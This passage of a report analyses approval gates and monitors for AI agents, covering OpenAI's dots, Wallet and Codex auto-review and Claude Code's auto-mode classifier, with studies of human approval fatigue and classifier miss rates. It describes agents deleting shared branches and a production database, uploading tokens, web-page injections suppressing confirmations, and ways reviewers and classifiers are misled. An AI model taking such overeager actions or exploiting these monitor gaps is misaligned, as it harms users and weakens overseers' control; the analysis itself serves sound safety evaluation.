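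ChatGPT agent refused account transfers and similar tasks less often than the o3 version of Operator. An agent that fails to refuse a transfer may still ask the user before making it, so the user would probably have a chance to stop it. The card does not report a test of refusals and confirmations together.

The results on data leaks show a weakness in relying on the model to ask for confirmation. The same model reads the web page, and a malicious page can contain text meant to keep it from asking. OpenAI measured these rates without its separate monitors and filters, which would probably stop some of the attacks.

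### What dots can do without asking

OpenAI launched its current personal agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026, so the 2025 rates do not show how often they ask for confirmation. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements among their tasks. Dots keep working between conversations, so requiring the user to watch would defeat much of their purpose.

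According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what a dot can do on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can write their own rules and that a separate check runs before a dot acts.

Purchases now have a stronger safeguard. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that requires a security check for every purchase and never gives the agent the user's card details. The user reviews the items and the total, selects a card, and approves the payment with a check such as a fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects users to delegate more of this over time. Wallet was first available to US subscribers on the Pro plan, and OpenAI extended it to the cheaper Plus plan in December, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots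 opens up*.

OpenAI has loosened its rule for passwords. Operator required users to take over and enter them, but a dot can sign in with a saved login once the user approves. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) points out that the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. One approval can therefore let the dot do anything a signed-in customer can do on that site, subject to its other checks.

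OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* also describes four permission levels for connected apps such as email and file storage. ChatGPT can ask before doing anything, ask only before making changes, approve low-risk actions automatically, or, for some apps, carry out every supported action without asking. An action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Examples include sending an invitation, editing a file and making a purchase. ChatGPT may also deny an action instead of asking.

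### Refundable bookings and saved drafts

A hotel booking with free cancellation becomes an external commitment only after the cancellation deadline, because the guest can withdraw without the hotel's agreement until then. Suppose a dot books a $400 room and has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong dates. If the room is non-refundable, the expected loss is $20, so a $2 review is worthwhile. If the user can cancel for free and would notice the mistake in time 90% of the time, the expected loss is $2 and the review only breaks even.

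Wallet requires approval in both cases. Approval may be unnecessary for a traveller who checks every booking, but free cancellation does not help someone who only notices at the airport that the dates are wrong.

Many email services save a draft automatically while the agent is typing, which changes the user's account but normally reaches nobody else. In OpenAI's example, Operator writes the draft and asks only before sending it, so the user can check the recipient and the wording. If it asked before it started writing, there would be no wording to check.

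When the agent should ask the user depends on who can see the saved text. In a shared mailbox, colleagues may read a draft before anyone sends it. Some web forms transmit text as the user types, so asking just before the agent presses the submit button would be too late, and the disclosure can't be undone. The ChatGPT agent card lists typing personal information into an online form as a way the agent could reveal private data by mistake.

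### Spending limits and small purchases

A user who gives an agent standing permission to spend money makes the main decision when granting it. A limit of $200 per purchase does not cap the total loss at $200, because the agent can make many purchases. The risk depends on the limit, how often the agent can spend, and how long the permission lasts.

OpenAI's earlier shopping feature, Instant Checkout, used much narrower permissions. The Mobile Indian reported that each payment token was valid only for specific amounts and merchants. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI retired the feature in March 2026 after errors and low merchant adoption. The blog Beeble describes broader limits for Visa purchases through ChatGPT, such as $200 per transaction or a monthly total, although most purchases still need approval.

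Small purchases can add up even when reviewing each one would cost more than it saves. Suppose an agent places 30 orders for office supplies in a month, at $40 each, and each order has a 2% chance of being wrong. The expected loss per order is 80 cents, which is less than the $2 cost of a review. Over the month, the agent spends $1,200 and the expected loss is $24, while reviewing every order would cost $60.

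This calculation changes if the mistakes are related. If the agent has misunderstood which printer the office owns, all 30 orders of ink will be wrong. With a 2% chance of that misunderstanding, the expected loss is still $24, but a single $2 review of the first order could prevent all of it. A gate that assesses each order separately would skip that review. Asking the user about all 30 orders would probably catch the mistake, but they might start approving by reflex long before the last one.

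A monthly cap limits the damage if nobody notices the mistake. Software has to keep the running total, because no single order looks unusual. OpenAI offers businesses such a cap on some of its own charges. A company that lets ChatGPT buy more credits automatically when its balance runs low can set a monthly limit on those purchases. The limit is optional and does not apply to what an agent buys from shops.

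### Codex and the edge of the workspace

Whether an action by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, needs review depends mainly on where it takes place. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands inside its workspace, typically the project folder, but has no network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the operating system enforces these limits. Codex has to request approval to act outside this restricted environment, called a sandbox.

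The user reviews these requests by default, but OpenAI also lets users assign eligible ones to a second model. OpenAI's *Auto-review* emphasises that this changes the reviewer and leaves the boundary where it was. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's own use:

| Outcome | Actions out of 10,000 |
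|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Without automatic review, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

Crossing the boundary is a weak sign of danger, since the reviewer approved 99% of the requests, many of which were ordinary network calls or simple scripts. But the boundary catches most direct effects on outsiders, because an agent without network access can't send an email or make a payment. It would also have caught the request that deleted PocketOS's database.

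The reviewing model considers what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects. It is supposed to block serious or hard-to-reverse harm, such as leaking secrets, deleting data or weakening security settings, but it can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. Trębacz and colleagues keep it separate from the coding agent because that agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat the boundary as another obstacle.

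The researchers tested the reviewer on real requests that users had approved and on artificial dangerous ones. It approved 99.1% of the real requests and denied 90.3% of the overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It also denied 99.3% of attempts to use hidden instructions to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. This denial rate fell to 90.2% when the researchers included attempts to delete or tamper with data. They considered most of the additional attacks it missed too minor to block.

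Suppose one in every 1,000 requests is dangerous. At the rates for overeager actions, the reviewer would stop about 90 of the 100 dangerous requests in every 100,000, along with about 900 harmless ones. Most denials would therefore be mistakes, but these would do fairly little harm, since Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials. The ten or so dangerous actions that got through could do far more harm, depending on what they did.

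The rule leaves most of the agent's work unreviewed, including damage inside the workspace. Codex could delete a week of unsaved changes to a project without crossing the boundary. A workspace boundary alone would probably have let through the hidden damage in the Caper tests. A change inside the workspace can also reach outsiders later if, for example, another program automatically publishes the folder's contents.

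Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer never sees actions inside the sandbox. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent.

### Controls that depend on the model

OpenAI's products combine training models to request approval with approval gates enforced by software. With training alone, a purchase can go through if the model fails to request approval. A software gate holds the purchase whether or not the model classifies it as needing approval.

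| Product | Control | What applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and ChatGPT agent | Asking before a purchase or message | The model's training |
| Operator and ChatGPT agent | Pausing on sensitive sites when the user leaves | Software |
| Dots | Approval of each payment through Wallet | Software |
| Codex | Keeping the agent inside its workspace | The operating system |
| Codex | Deciding whether an action can go outside | The user or a reviewing model |

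An enforced gate only affects actions that pass through it. Wallet can hold a payment made through it, but many shops store customers' cards. A dot signed in to such a shop might be able to place an order without using Wallet, and the user would then depend on the dot's other checks.

Users can also run Codex in a full-access mode with no sandbox or approval prompts, which leaves only the model's training to restrain it. The internal configuration that OpenAI has published does not allow this mode and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar website.

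A user can undo much of the protection without choosing full access. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox, which lets the agent do almost anything. One configuration let Codex start another copy of itself with its safeguards turned off. Trębacz and colleagues attribute such workarounds to frustration with the default mode, which can stop an agent every few minutes to ask about a routine web request.

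## How people respond to approval prompts in Claude Code

An approval gate that sends the right actions to a person can still fail if that person approves them without looking. How closely people look depends partly on how many requests they get. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use gives a rough idea of how many requests a consequence-based gate would produce.

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. Claude read each call in context, including the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. It rated the call's risk and the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, and judged whether a person was involved and whether anyone could reverse the action.

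By these ratings, 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper bound. Anthropic checked Claude's ratings by hand and found that ratings of no involvement were nearly always right, but some calls rated as having a person involved had none. A person could also be involved without approving the action. However, Anthropic could not see any reviews its customers carried out later in their own systems.

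### Reviewing only irreversible actions

A gate that stopped only irreversible actions would send about 8 of every 1,000 actions to a person. The workspace boundary in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex stopped 72 per 1,000.

The review load would vary widely between agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sampled calls, and a long coding task adds many small, reversible edits to the sample. An agent that answers customers' emails would take irreversible actions far more often.

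Such a gate would miss harm that spreads before anyone reverses it. The riskier groups of calls in Anthropic's sample included deploying fixes to live web applications and retrieving patients' medical records. A bad fix can take a service down before an engineer rolls it back, and a medical record can't be made private again once the wrong person has seen it.

The gate would also miss irreversible actions that the rating model misclassified as reversible. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database wrongly treated its environment as a test one, and a model rating the call from the same context might have made the same mistake. A stricter definition, such as Waghmare and Sufi's, which counts changes to database rows as irreversible, would catch more of these actions but also interrupt the agent more often.

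### When Claude stops to ask

Anthropic also used 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions to compare how often Claude paused to ask a question with how often users interrupted it. Both happened more on complex tasks, but Claude's questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked questions more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

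These questions are useful because people supervise complex work less closely. In the API sample, a person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. An agent that asks when it is unsure can therefore add reviews that a fixed rule would not trigger.

The finding does not support skipping review when the agent is confident. Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before an action. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The study also did not measure whether tasks would have gone wrong if Claude had not asked.

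Users relied less on approvals as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with about 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Stepping in can work when the agent makes a bad edit, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

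### What users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

People can review prompts carefully and still have a high approval rate. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous command, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of the prompts. The model that reviews Codex's requests approves about 99%. To find out whether people read the prompts, someone has to observe how they respond to a dangerous one.

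Other figures suggest that many users do not want to read approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% have written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules cover an interpreter such as Python, the same workaround that OpenAI found among its own staff.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when asked to approve the work as a whole.

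Developers give mixed accounts of how carefully they review permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, followed by a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that pausing to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". But 76.6% of the survey respondents said they adjust to the stakes, looking more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

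Reading a prompt carefully does not help much if it leaves out what matters. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

### One dangerous command in a routine session

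Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to measure how often people stop a dangerous command. The testers were told they were joining a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for the test rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

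The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one blocked a command that the other allowed, which is enough to calculate how often both blocked a command and how often both allowed it.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A person would have added little as a second check behind the classifier. Testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5.2%), which would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught, so testers and the classifier tended to miss the same ones.

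People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous command's position was random. If testers who clicked through quickly saw more prompts, part of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

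### What a 13.6% catch rate does to the cost rule

Under the opening section's formula for imperfect reviewers, a review is worthwhile only when the chance of an error exceeds c_l / (r × c_w), where r is the share of errors the reviewer catches. If the people reviewing a $200 refund catch errors at the same rate as the testers, and each review costs $2, the threshold is 2 / (0.136 × 200), or about 7.4%. The agent can then skip review when its confidence exceeds about 0.93.

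| Reviewer | Share of errors caught | Confidence needed to skip a refund review |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.99 |
| Early in a session | 17% | 0.94 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 0.93 |
| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.80 |

The threshold is lower because the review achieves less, not because the agent is safer. At 95% confidence, the average tester would prevent only $1.36 of a refund's $10 expected loss, which is less than the $2 the review costs.

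Someone who clicks without reading also spends less time. If the click costs 10 cents, the threshold rises to 0.996 and the prompt is once again worth showing, although it still prevents only $1.36 of the $10.

The same review of the $200,000 database deletion would prevent an expected loss of $1,360 at 95% confidence, so it is easily worth $2. But $8,640 of expected loss would remain. A company with reviewers like these needs a tested backup or narrower permissions much more than it needs another prompt.

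### How far the result can be trusted

The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. It is unclear which effect was larger. Their skill level is also unclear, because Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, while a chart caption calls them developers.

Data from real projects show a similar pattern, although they cover reviews of finished code rather than approvals of single commands. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by agents. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments fell by 22%. The approval rate for changes written by people fell over the same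 period.

Yu and colleagues consider habit the most likely explanation, but the agents may have improved instead, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their work with fewer comments. The study did not measure code quality, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Testers who saw several dangerous commands in a session would probably start looking for them, so it helps to plant only one. People are much better at catching dangerous commands when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Across 409,000 decisions, about 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two thirds of them. Players missed only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands.

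The two groups saw different commands and had different incentives, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, the game suggests that many people can recognise a destructive command when they are looking for one. Dangerous commands are probably rarer in everyday work than in Anthropic's test, so people may usually be less vigilant than they appeared in the test.

Because the test used only one command per person, the 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt, or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. Choosing better reviewers would help only in the first case.

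Anthropic was also testing its own product. It published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default, and it benefits when customers let Claude work for longer. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands or report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked. If Anthropic chose commands that suited the classifier, the classifier's 89% would be inflated, but that alone would not explain why people approved commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous.

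In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a response to the announcement, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompting does not keep people safe. He points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

The rough size of the figure matters more than its exact value. If real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss about 59% of them, and the refund threshold would be about 0.975.

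The experiment also provides little evidence about people who carefully review a few important actions. In its earlier post, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who already check every action carefully. In August, the company still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Fewer prompts

The decline from 17% to 5% suggests that cutting the number of prompts would help with fatigue, but it would not be enough. A reviewer who stayed as alert as the testers were early in their sessions would still approve about five out of six dangerous commands.

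In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that fewer prompts can even coincide with weaker protection. In the experiment, 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its assigned tasks. One group decided on every action, and a second decided on only the 10 that a model passed to them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

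| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules did worst mainly because participants seldom used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants who decided on every action approved only 40% of the same actions. Participants wrote only 16 "never" rules, which blocked 31 actions without anyone having to review them.

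Yan's study does not directly test fatigue, since 18 actions are too few to show the decline that Anthropic saw after 50. Yan also added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment. Some of the unrequested actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, were harmless, and participants may have been happy to have them done. But every prompt described the action in plain language, and 35% of those who decided on every action still approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Clear wording and a short list therefore don't guarantee that people will refuse such an action.

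### Reviewing plans

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several ways for people to do more than approve or reject, including reviewing a plan before the agent starts and flagging irreversible actions. Users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they engage with them, perhaps because they care about what a plan covers and see plans less often than commands.

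The fact that users reject some plans does not show that they catch dangerous steps. A user may reject a plan because it would take too long or use the wrong library. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that measures how many people notice a harmful step hidden in a plan.

A plan also cannot cover what the agent decides later. PocketOS's agent decided on the deletion partway through routine work, so a user who had approved a sensible plan at the start would have had no chance to object to it. Plan review therefore works best alongside a gate that stops irreversible actions the plan did not mention.

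### Limits on reviewers' workload

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends limiting how many requests each person reviews in a given period, with a separate limit for each level of risk. A company would track how long reviewers spend on each request and how often they refuse one. If requests exceeded the limit, it would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. Neither group tested its proposals.

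The case for a limit has support from a simulation in Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews and then gets worse. After ℓ reviews, the share caught is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45 reviews, and 20% from the 65th review onwards. Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. When the gate sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, the share of dangerous ones that got through fell to 42%, even though the gate let some of them run without review.

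An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying a malicious action among routine requests. In the simulation with 50 filler actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when the gate sent most routine actions to the reviewer, and never when it sent about a quarter of them.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and Anthropic's testers did far worse than the curve predicts. Even early in their sessions, they caught about 17%, which is below the simulated reviewer's lowest level. The simulation shows why asking for approval of every action can backfire, but its numbers aren't reliable enough to set a limit.

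According to Anthropic's figures, 0.8% of actions are irreversible. A reviewer prompted only for those would reach 50 prompts after about 6,250 actions, compared with 50 actions if every action required a prompt.

### Planting test errors

A company can measure its own reviewers the way Anthropic did. Reid and colleagues recommend inserting known errors into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also suggest giving reviewers past cases with plenty of time to judge them, then comparing the results with their results under a normal workload. A large gap would point to overload, while poor results in both would suggest that the reviewers lack the knowledge or information to judge.

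This gives the value of r used in the cost rule, although a small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 27 of 30 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. The company also has to plant errors that resemble the ones it fears, because reviewers who catch an extra zero in a refund may still miss a payment to the wrong supplier.

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making bad requests less rare, as they were in the browser game. That benefit is untested for agent approvals, and reviewers could learn to spot the tests instead of the errors. Each planted request also adds to the reviewers' workload, and the system must discard it even if a reviewer approves it.

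## Automatic approval by consequence in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode gives most approval decisions to a classifier instead of a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as an optional preview for Team plan customers. In August, Anthropic began making it the default for most subscribers. *Permission modes* now lists it as the default on every plan for interactive use in a terminal or VS Code. When a script runs Claude Code unattended, it starts in manual mode unless the developer chooses otherwise.

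Auto mode does not use the agent's report of its own confidence. At launch, Anthropic gave three examples from its internal incident log of the behaviour it wanted to stop. Claude had deleted shared branches of a project after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to run a migration on a production database. Anthropic considers all three actions overeager, and an agent can be quite confident that an overeager action will work.

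### Three tiers

Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers by consequence. Tools that only read, such as a file search, run immediately because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because a programmer can review them and restore the old text with version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and edits elsewhere on the computer.

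Users can write rules to allow or forbid particular commands. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as the blanket permission for Python that many users had written.

*SWE-BENIGN* (2026) is a collection of 4,000 harmless actions from real Claude Code sessions. Under auto mode's rules, 1,008 reads and 882 edits or new files run unchecked, and the other 2,110 actions go to the classifier for review. All but 59 of those 2,110 are shell commands. The actions come from 61 people who had turned off permission prompts, so the proportions may differ for other users.

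The exemption for project edits has the same weakness as Codex's workspace boundary, since version control can't restore uncommitted work. A running service may also read a changed settings file before anyone reviews it.

### What the classifier judges

At launch, the classifier had more than twenty rules for what to block, in four groups:

- **Destruction and exposure:** deleting cloud storage in bulk, overwriting a project's shared history, or sending internal data outside.
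- **Weaker security:** turning off logging, or changing the agent's own permissions.
- **Trust boundaries:** running code from an unfamiliar source, or searching for login credentials to use.
- **Bypassing review or affecting others:** deploying to a live system, or changing shared resources that the agent did not create.

By default, the classifier trusts only the project the user is working in, and users can add their company's servers and storage. It is supposed to judge what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script.

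An action that matches a rule can still run if it fits a listed exception or the user authorised it. The classifier treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user indicates otherwise.

The check has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no result without reasoning, and its instructions favour blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model checks the action again with step-by-step reasoning. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

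The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the agent owned the resource it was trying to delete. It removed the results because a web page or file can contain an attacker's instructions.

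Anthropic found that the classifier became less accurate on overeager actions when it could also read the explanations and results. When it could read only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. This fits the replay of the Mythos 5 incident, in which a monitor flagged far more of the agent's actions when it could not read the reasoning.

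Without the results, however, the classifier lacks some facts it needs. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

### Results at launch

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

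| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about 9 of the 52 actions, and with so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee had refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune the fast filter, which may make the filter's own figure too favourable.

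Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous and overeager. The filter alone would miss about 7 of them and block about 8,500 harmless actions. Both stages together would miss 17 and block about 400 harmless actions. The second stage avoids about 780 false blocks for each extra dangerous action it lets through.

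A false block usually only forces a retry. If a retry costs 10 cents, the second stage saves money as long as the average missed action costs less than about $78. A lost afternoon's work on a small script may fall below that threshold, but the $200,000 database deletion in the opening section does not. A gate could keep the stricter filter for the most costly categories of action and use the second stage for the rest.

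### Danger and consent

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a project, and copies may exist on the user's computer and on a server that colleagues share. Claude listed the branches on the server, selected some by matching their names to a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The command is plainly destructive, and the request does not show that the user wanted it, because they may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

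Anthropic says auto mode should block that deletion. But in most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger and then accepted weak evidence of consent. In one case, a user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In others, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar later one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

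A better estimate of consequences would not have prevented these misses. Deleting a shared branch is equally hard to reverse whether or not the user asked for it, so a gate based only on consequences would have to allow both deletions or block both.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that act as gates can make this distinction. Its 50 scenarios involve operations such as refunds and software deployments. Each scenario has four versions that keep the operation fixed, including the amount and the recipient, and change only the evidence of permission. The operation is allowed in two versions and forbidden in the other two, for example because someone has withdrawn the authority to issue refunds. A gate that always allows or always blocks therefore gets half the cases wrong.

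The researchers did not test auto mode. Two of the eight gates they did test were right on all 160 test cases: Qwen3.5-27B, a general model, and gpt-oss-safeguard, which is built to apply written policies. Nemotron, a safety model from Nvidia, allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, allowed 72, probably because a refund doesn't look harmful in itself.

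The perfect scores suggest that a model can apply permissions reliably when it has the policy and all the evidence, but auto mode's classifier often has only a short request and a command. Knowing the permissions is also not enough. In the Caper tests, most tasks with hidden damage still ended in harm with gpt-oss-safeguard as the gate, because the command's text did not reveal the damage.

A gate can also look effective without judging whether an action is permitted. In one set-up, a smaller Qwen model stopped all 80 forbidden operations, which is a perfect score if only prevented harm is counted. But 58 of those stops happened because the software could not read the format of the model's answer, and the model also stopped 70 of the 80 permitted operations.

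On 1,215 requests based on formal access rules, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one and wrongly refused ten. Adding a second gate, which required gpt-oss-safeguard to agree, removed the one wrong approval but caused 171 more wrong refusals.

Auto mode relies heavily on the user's instructions when deciding which calls to allow. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, reports that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when the user's message contained the instruction to make it. This is reasonable if users mean what they type, but it does little to protect someone who pastes in an instruction without understanding it.

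### Deliberately ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 requests they wrote, much like "clean up old branches". The requests were to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. They varied in how clearly they named the target, how many items they could cover, and whether they concerned a high-impact system. A fixed rule determined which items each request authorised Claude to touch.

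Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 changes, of which 142 affected something outside the authorised set. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81%.

Part of the problem was that edits to files inside the project were exempt from the classifier's review. Claude made 93 of its changes (36.8%) this way, and 51 of those were unauthorised. These files held operational records, so editing them could have the same practical effect as running a command. Claude used whichever tool was available, and Ji and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to avoid the classifier.

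Even if the classifier had examined and blocked all 51 unauthorised edits, auto mode would still have missed 64 of the 142 unauthorised changes (45%).

The classifier's decisions on the other 160 changes had almost no relation to authorisation:

| Changes the classifier examined | Number | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | 91 | 29.7% |
| Authorised | 69 | 31.9% |

The comparison is rough because Claude sometimes retried a blocked command, and each attempt counted separately. But a classifier that could detect consent in these cases would have blocked far more of the unauthorised changes than the authorised ones.

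The classifier blocked more changes when a request concerned a high-impact system, such as a production queue. Auto mode blocked 25% of unauthorised changes to these systems, compared with 12% on low-impact systems, but it also blocked 35% of authorised changes, compared with 9%. Users doing permitted work on production systems therefore met many more refusals, and three quarters of the unauthorised changes to those systems still went ahead.

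The classifier often lacked the information to do better. Whether a user may cancel a job can depend on who owns it, but auto mode withholds some results from the classifier, including the listing that shows the owner. Giving the classifier trusted ownership facts directly from the system, rather than through the agent's transcript, might help without exposing it to an attacker's text.

Over whole tasks, auto mode made little difference. Claude completed 42 of the 128 safely with auto mode and 38 with no permission checks.

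Ji and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by using authorised and unauthorised items that closely resembled each other. They ran each request once, with one agent model, in simulated systems. Another model graded the changes, and a person who checked 50 of the grades agreed with 44.

### Why the published miss rates differ

Anthropic's August announcement includes two further figures, one from the experiment in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and one from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions.

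| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data leaks (March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Real overeager actions at Anthropic (March) | 52 | 17% |
| Unauthorised changes after ambiguous requests (April) | 142 | 81% |
| The same, counting only those the classifier examined | 91 | 70.3% |
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to testers (August) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks, before and after improvements (August) | Not published | 12%, then 7% |

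These tests define a dangerous action differently. Anthropic's set contains 52 actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged. Ji and colleagues counted any change to an item outside a list, even if nobody would have been upset. Uploading a secret to an unknown website is dangerous almost regardless of what the user typed, so a classifier can recognise it without determining whether the user consented. But cancelling the wrong one of two similar jobs is harmful only because of whose job it was.

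The tests also cover different parts of the system, since the 81% includes edits that bypass the classifier and the 70.3% does not. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since spring. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Results on the SABER benchmark differ too, because Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on an OpenAI model and counted harmful tasks rather than missed actions.

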